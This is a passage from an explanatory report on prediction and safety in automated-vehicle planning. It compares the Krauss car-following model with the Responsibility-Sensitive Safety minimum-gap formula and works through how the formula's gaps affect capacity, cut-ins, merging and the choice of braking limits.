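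The comparison also left out the main advantage of a reactive forecast, which is that it can show how the driver behind would respond to a planned manoeuvre. The Krauss method could not show this because it assumed that the truck would keep its speed and lane. The researchers also did not report a mixed method that extends the frontmost vehicle's measured acceleration and applies the Krauss rule to the vehicles behind it.

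Hamze and colleagues did use the Krauss rule over longer periods in another version of the controller, which simulated traffic beyond the planned steps to judge where a plan would lead. With perfect measurements and three planned steps, none of 100 runs ended in a collision without this extra simulation, 2 did when it covered another 2 s, and 10 did when it covered 4 s. They attribute the collisions to the growing mismatch between simulated and real traffic. The Krauss rule may not be the only cause, because the simulation also assumed that other vehicles would not change lanes and used a simple rule for the truck's own driving.

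### A distance that needs no forecast

A planner could avoid much of this by always keeping enough distance to stop, whatever the leader does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules based on this idea, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula for the minimum gap to a leader:

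$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Here $v_r$ is the follower's speed, $v_f$ the leader's speed and $\rho$ the follower's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at $a$ until it responds. The first two terms are the distance it covers in that time. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at $b_{\min}$, the gentlest braking the rule allows. The last term is the leader's stopping distance if it brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the rule allows for. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Apart from a standstill gap, the Krauss rule is the special case in which both cars brake equally hard and the follower does not accelerate while reacting.

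Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the follower takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². The follower then brakes at no less than 4 m/s², while the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 12.75 m before it responds and 84.5 m while braking, and the leader stops in 39.1 m. The minimum gap is therefore 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 m (2.3 s), so the familiar gap of 40 m would be too short.

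The formula uses only the two cars' current speeds and fixed limits, so it does not require a prediction of what the leader will do. If the gap falls below the minimum, the follower must start the prescribed braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that cars travelling in the same direction stay safe under this rule. If a car obeys the rule, a bad forecast of the leader may make the trip slower and less comfortable, but it cannot make the car rear-end the leader as long as the assumptions hold. This is the best argument that predictors need not model car-following closely.

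However, such gaps reduce the number of vehicles a lane can carry. Loulizi's seven drivers left average time gaps of 0.98 to 1.68 s at similar speeds. If every car is 5 m long and keeps the 58 m gap, a lane carries about 1,420 vehicles an hour, compared with about 2,120 at a time gap of 1.5 s.

Large gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in, and the car then has to brake to restore its distance. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) estimates that drivers who exploit automated vehicles in this way reduce a road's capacity by about 1% if each disturbance lasts 5 s and about 9% if it lasts 25 s.

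Merging is harder still. If the autonomous vehicle leaves 58 m both ahead and behind, it needs an opening of about 121 m, and more if the driver behind takes longer to react than the assumed 0.5 s. Openings that long are rare on busy roads. A planner that accepts a shorter one has to predict that the driver behind will slow down, so it again depends on how accurately the predictor captures car following.

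The guarantee also depends on the braking limits. The next table changes only these and keeps both cars at 25 m/s.

| Follower's guaranteed braking | Leader's hardest braking | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 86 m | 3.5 s |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | 2.3 s |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 45 m | 1.8 s |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m | 1.2 s |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 16 m | 0.6 s |

A company can therefore meet the rule with almost any gap found in normal traffic by choosing suitable limits. If it assumes leaders never brake harder than 6 m/s² but one brakes at 8 m/s², the 45 m gap is 13 m too short. A leader that hits a stationary lorry stops faster than any braking limit allows. The follower's limit is uncertain too, because it depends on the tyres, the load and the road surface.

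Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers and regulators to settle these values together. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, says that traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle's specifications determine the values. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) calls tuning them an active field of research. Recorded traffic can show how hard leaders usually brake, but the formula depends on the hardest a leader might ever brake, and recordings contain few examples of that.
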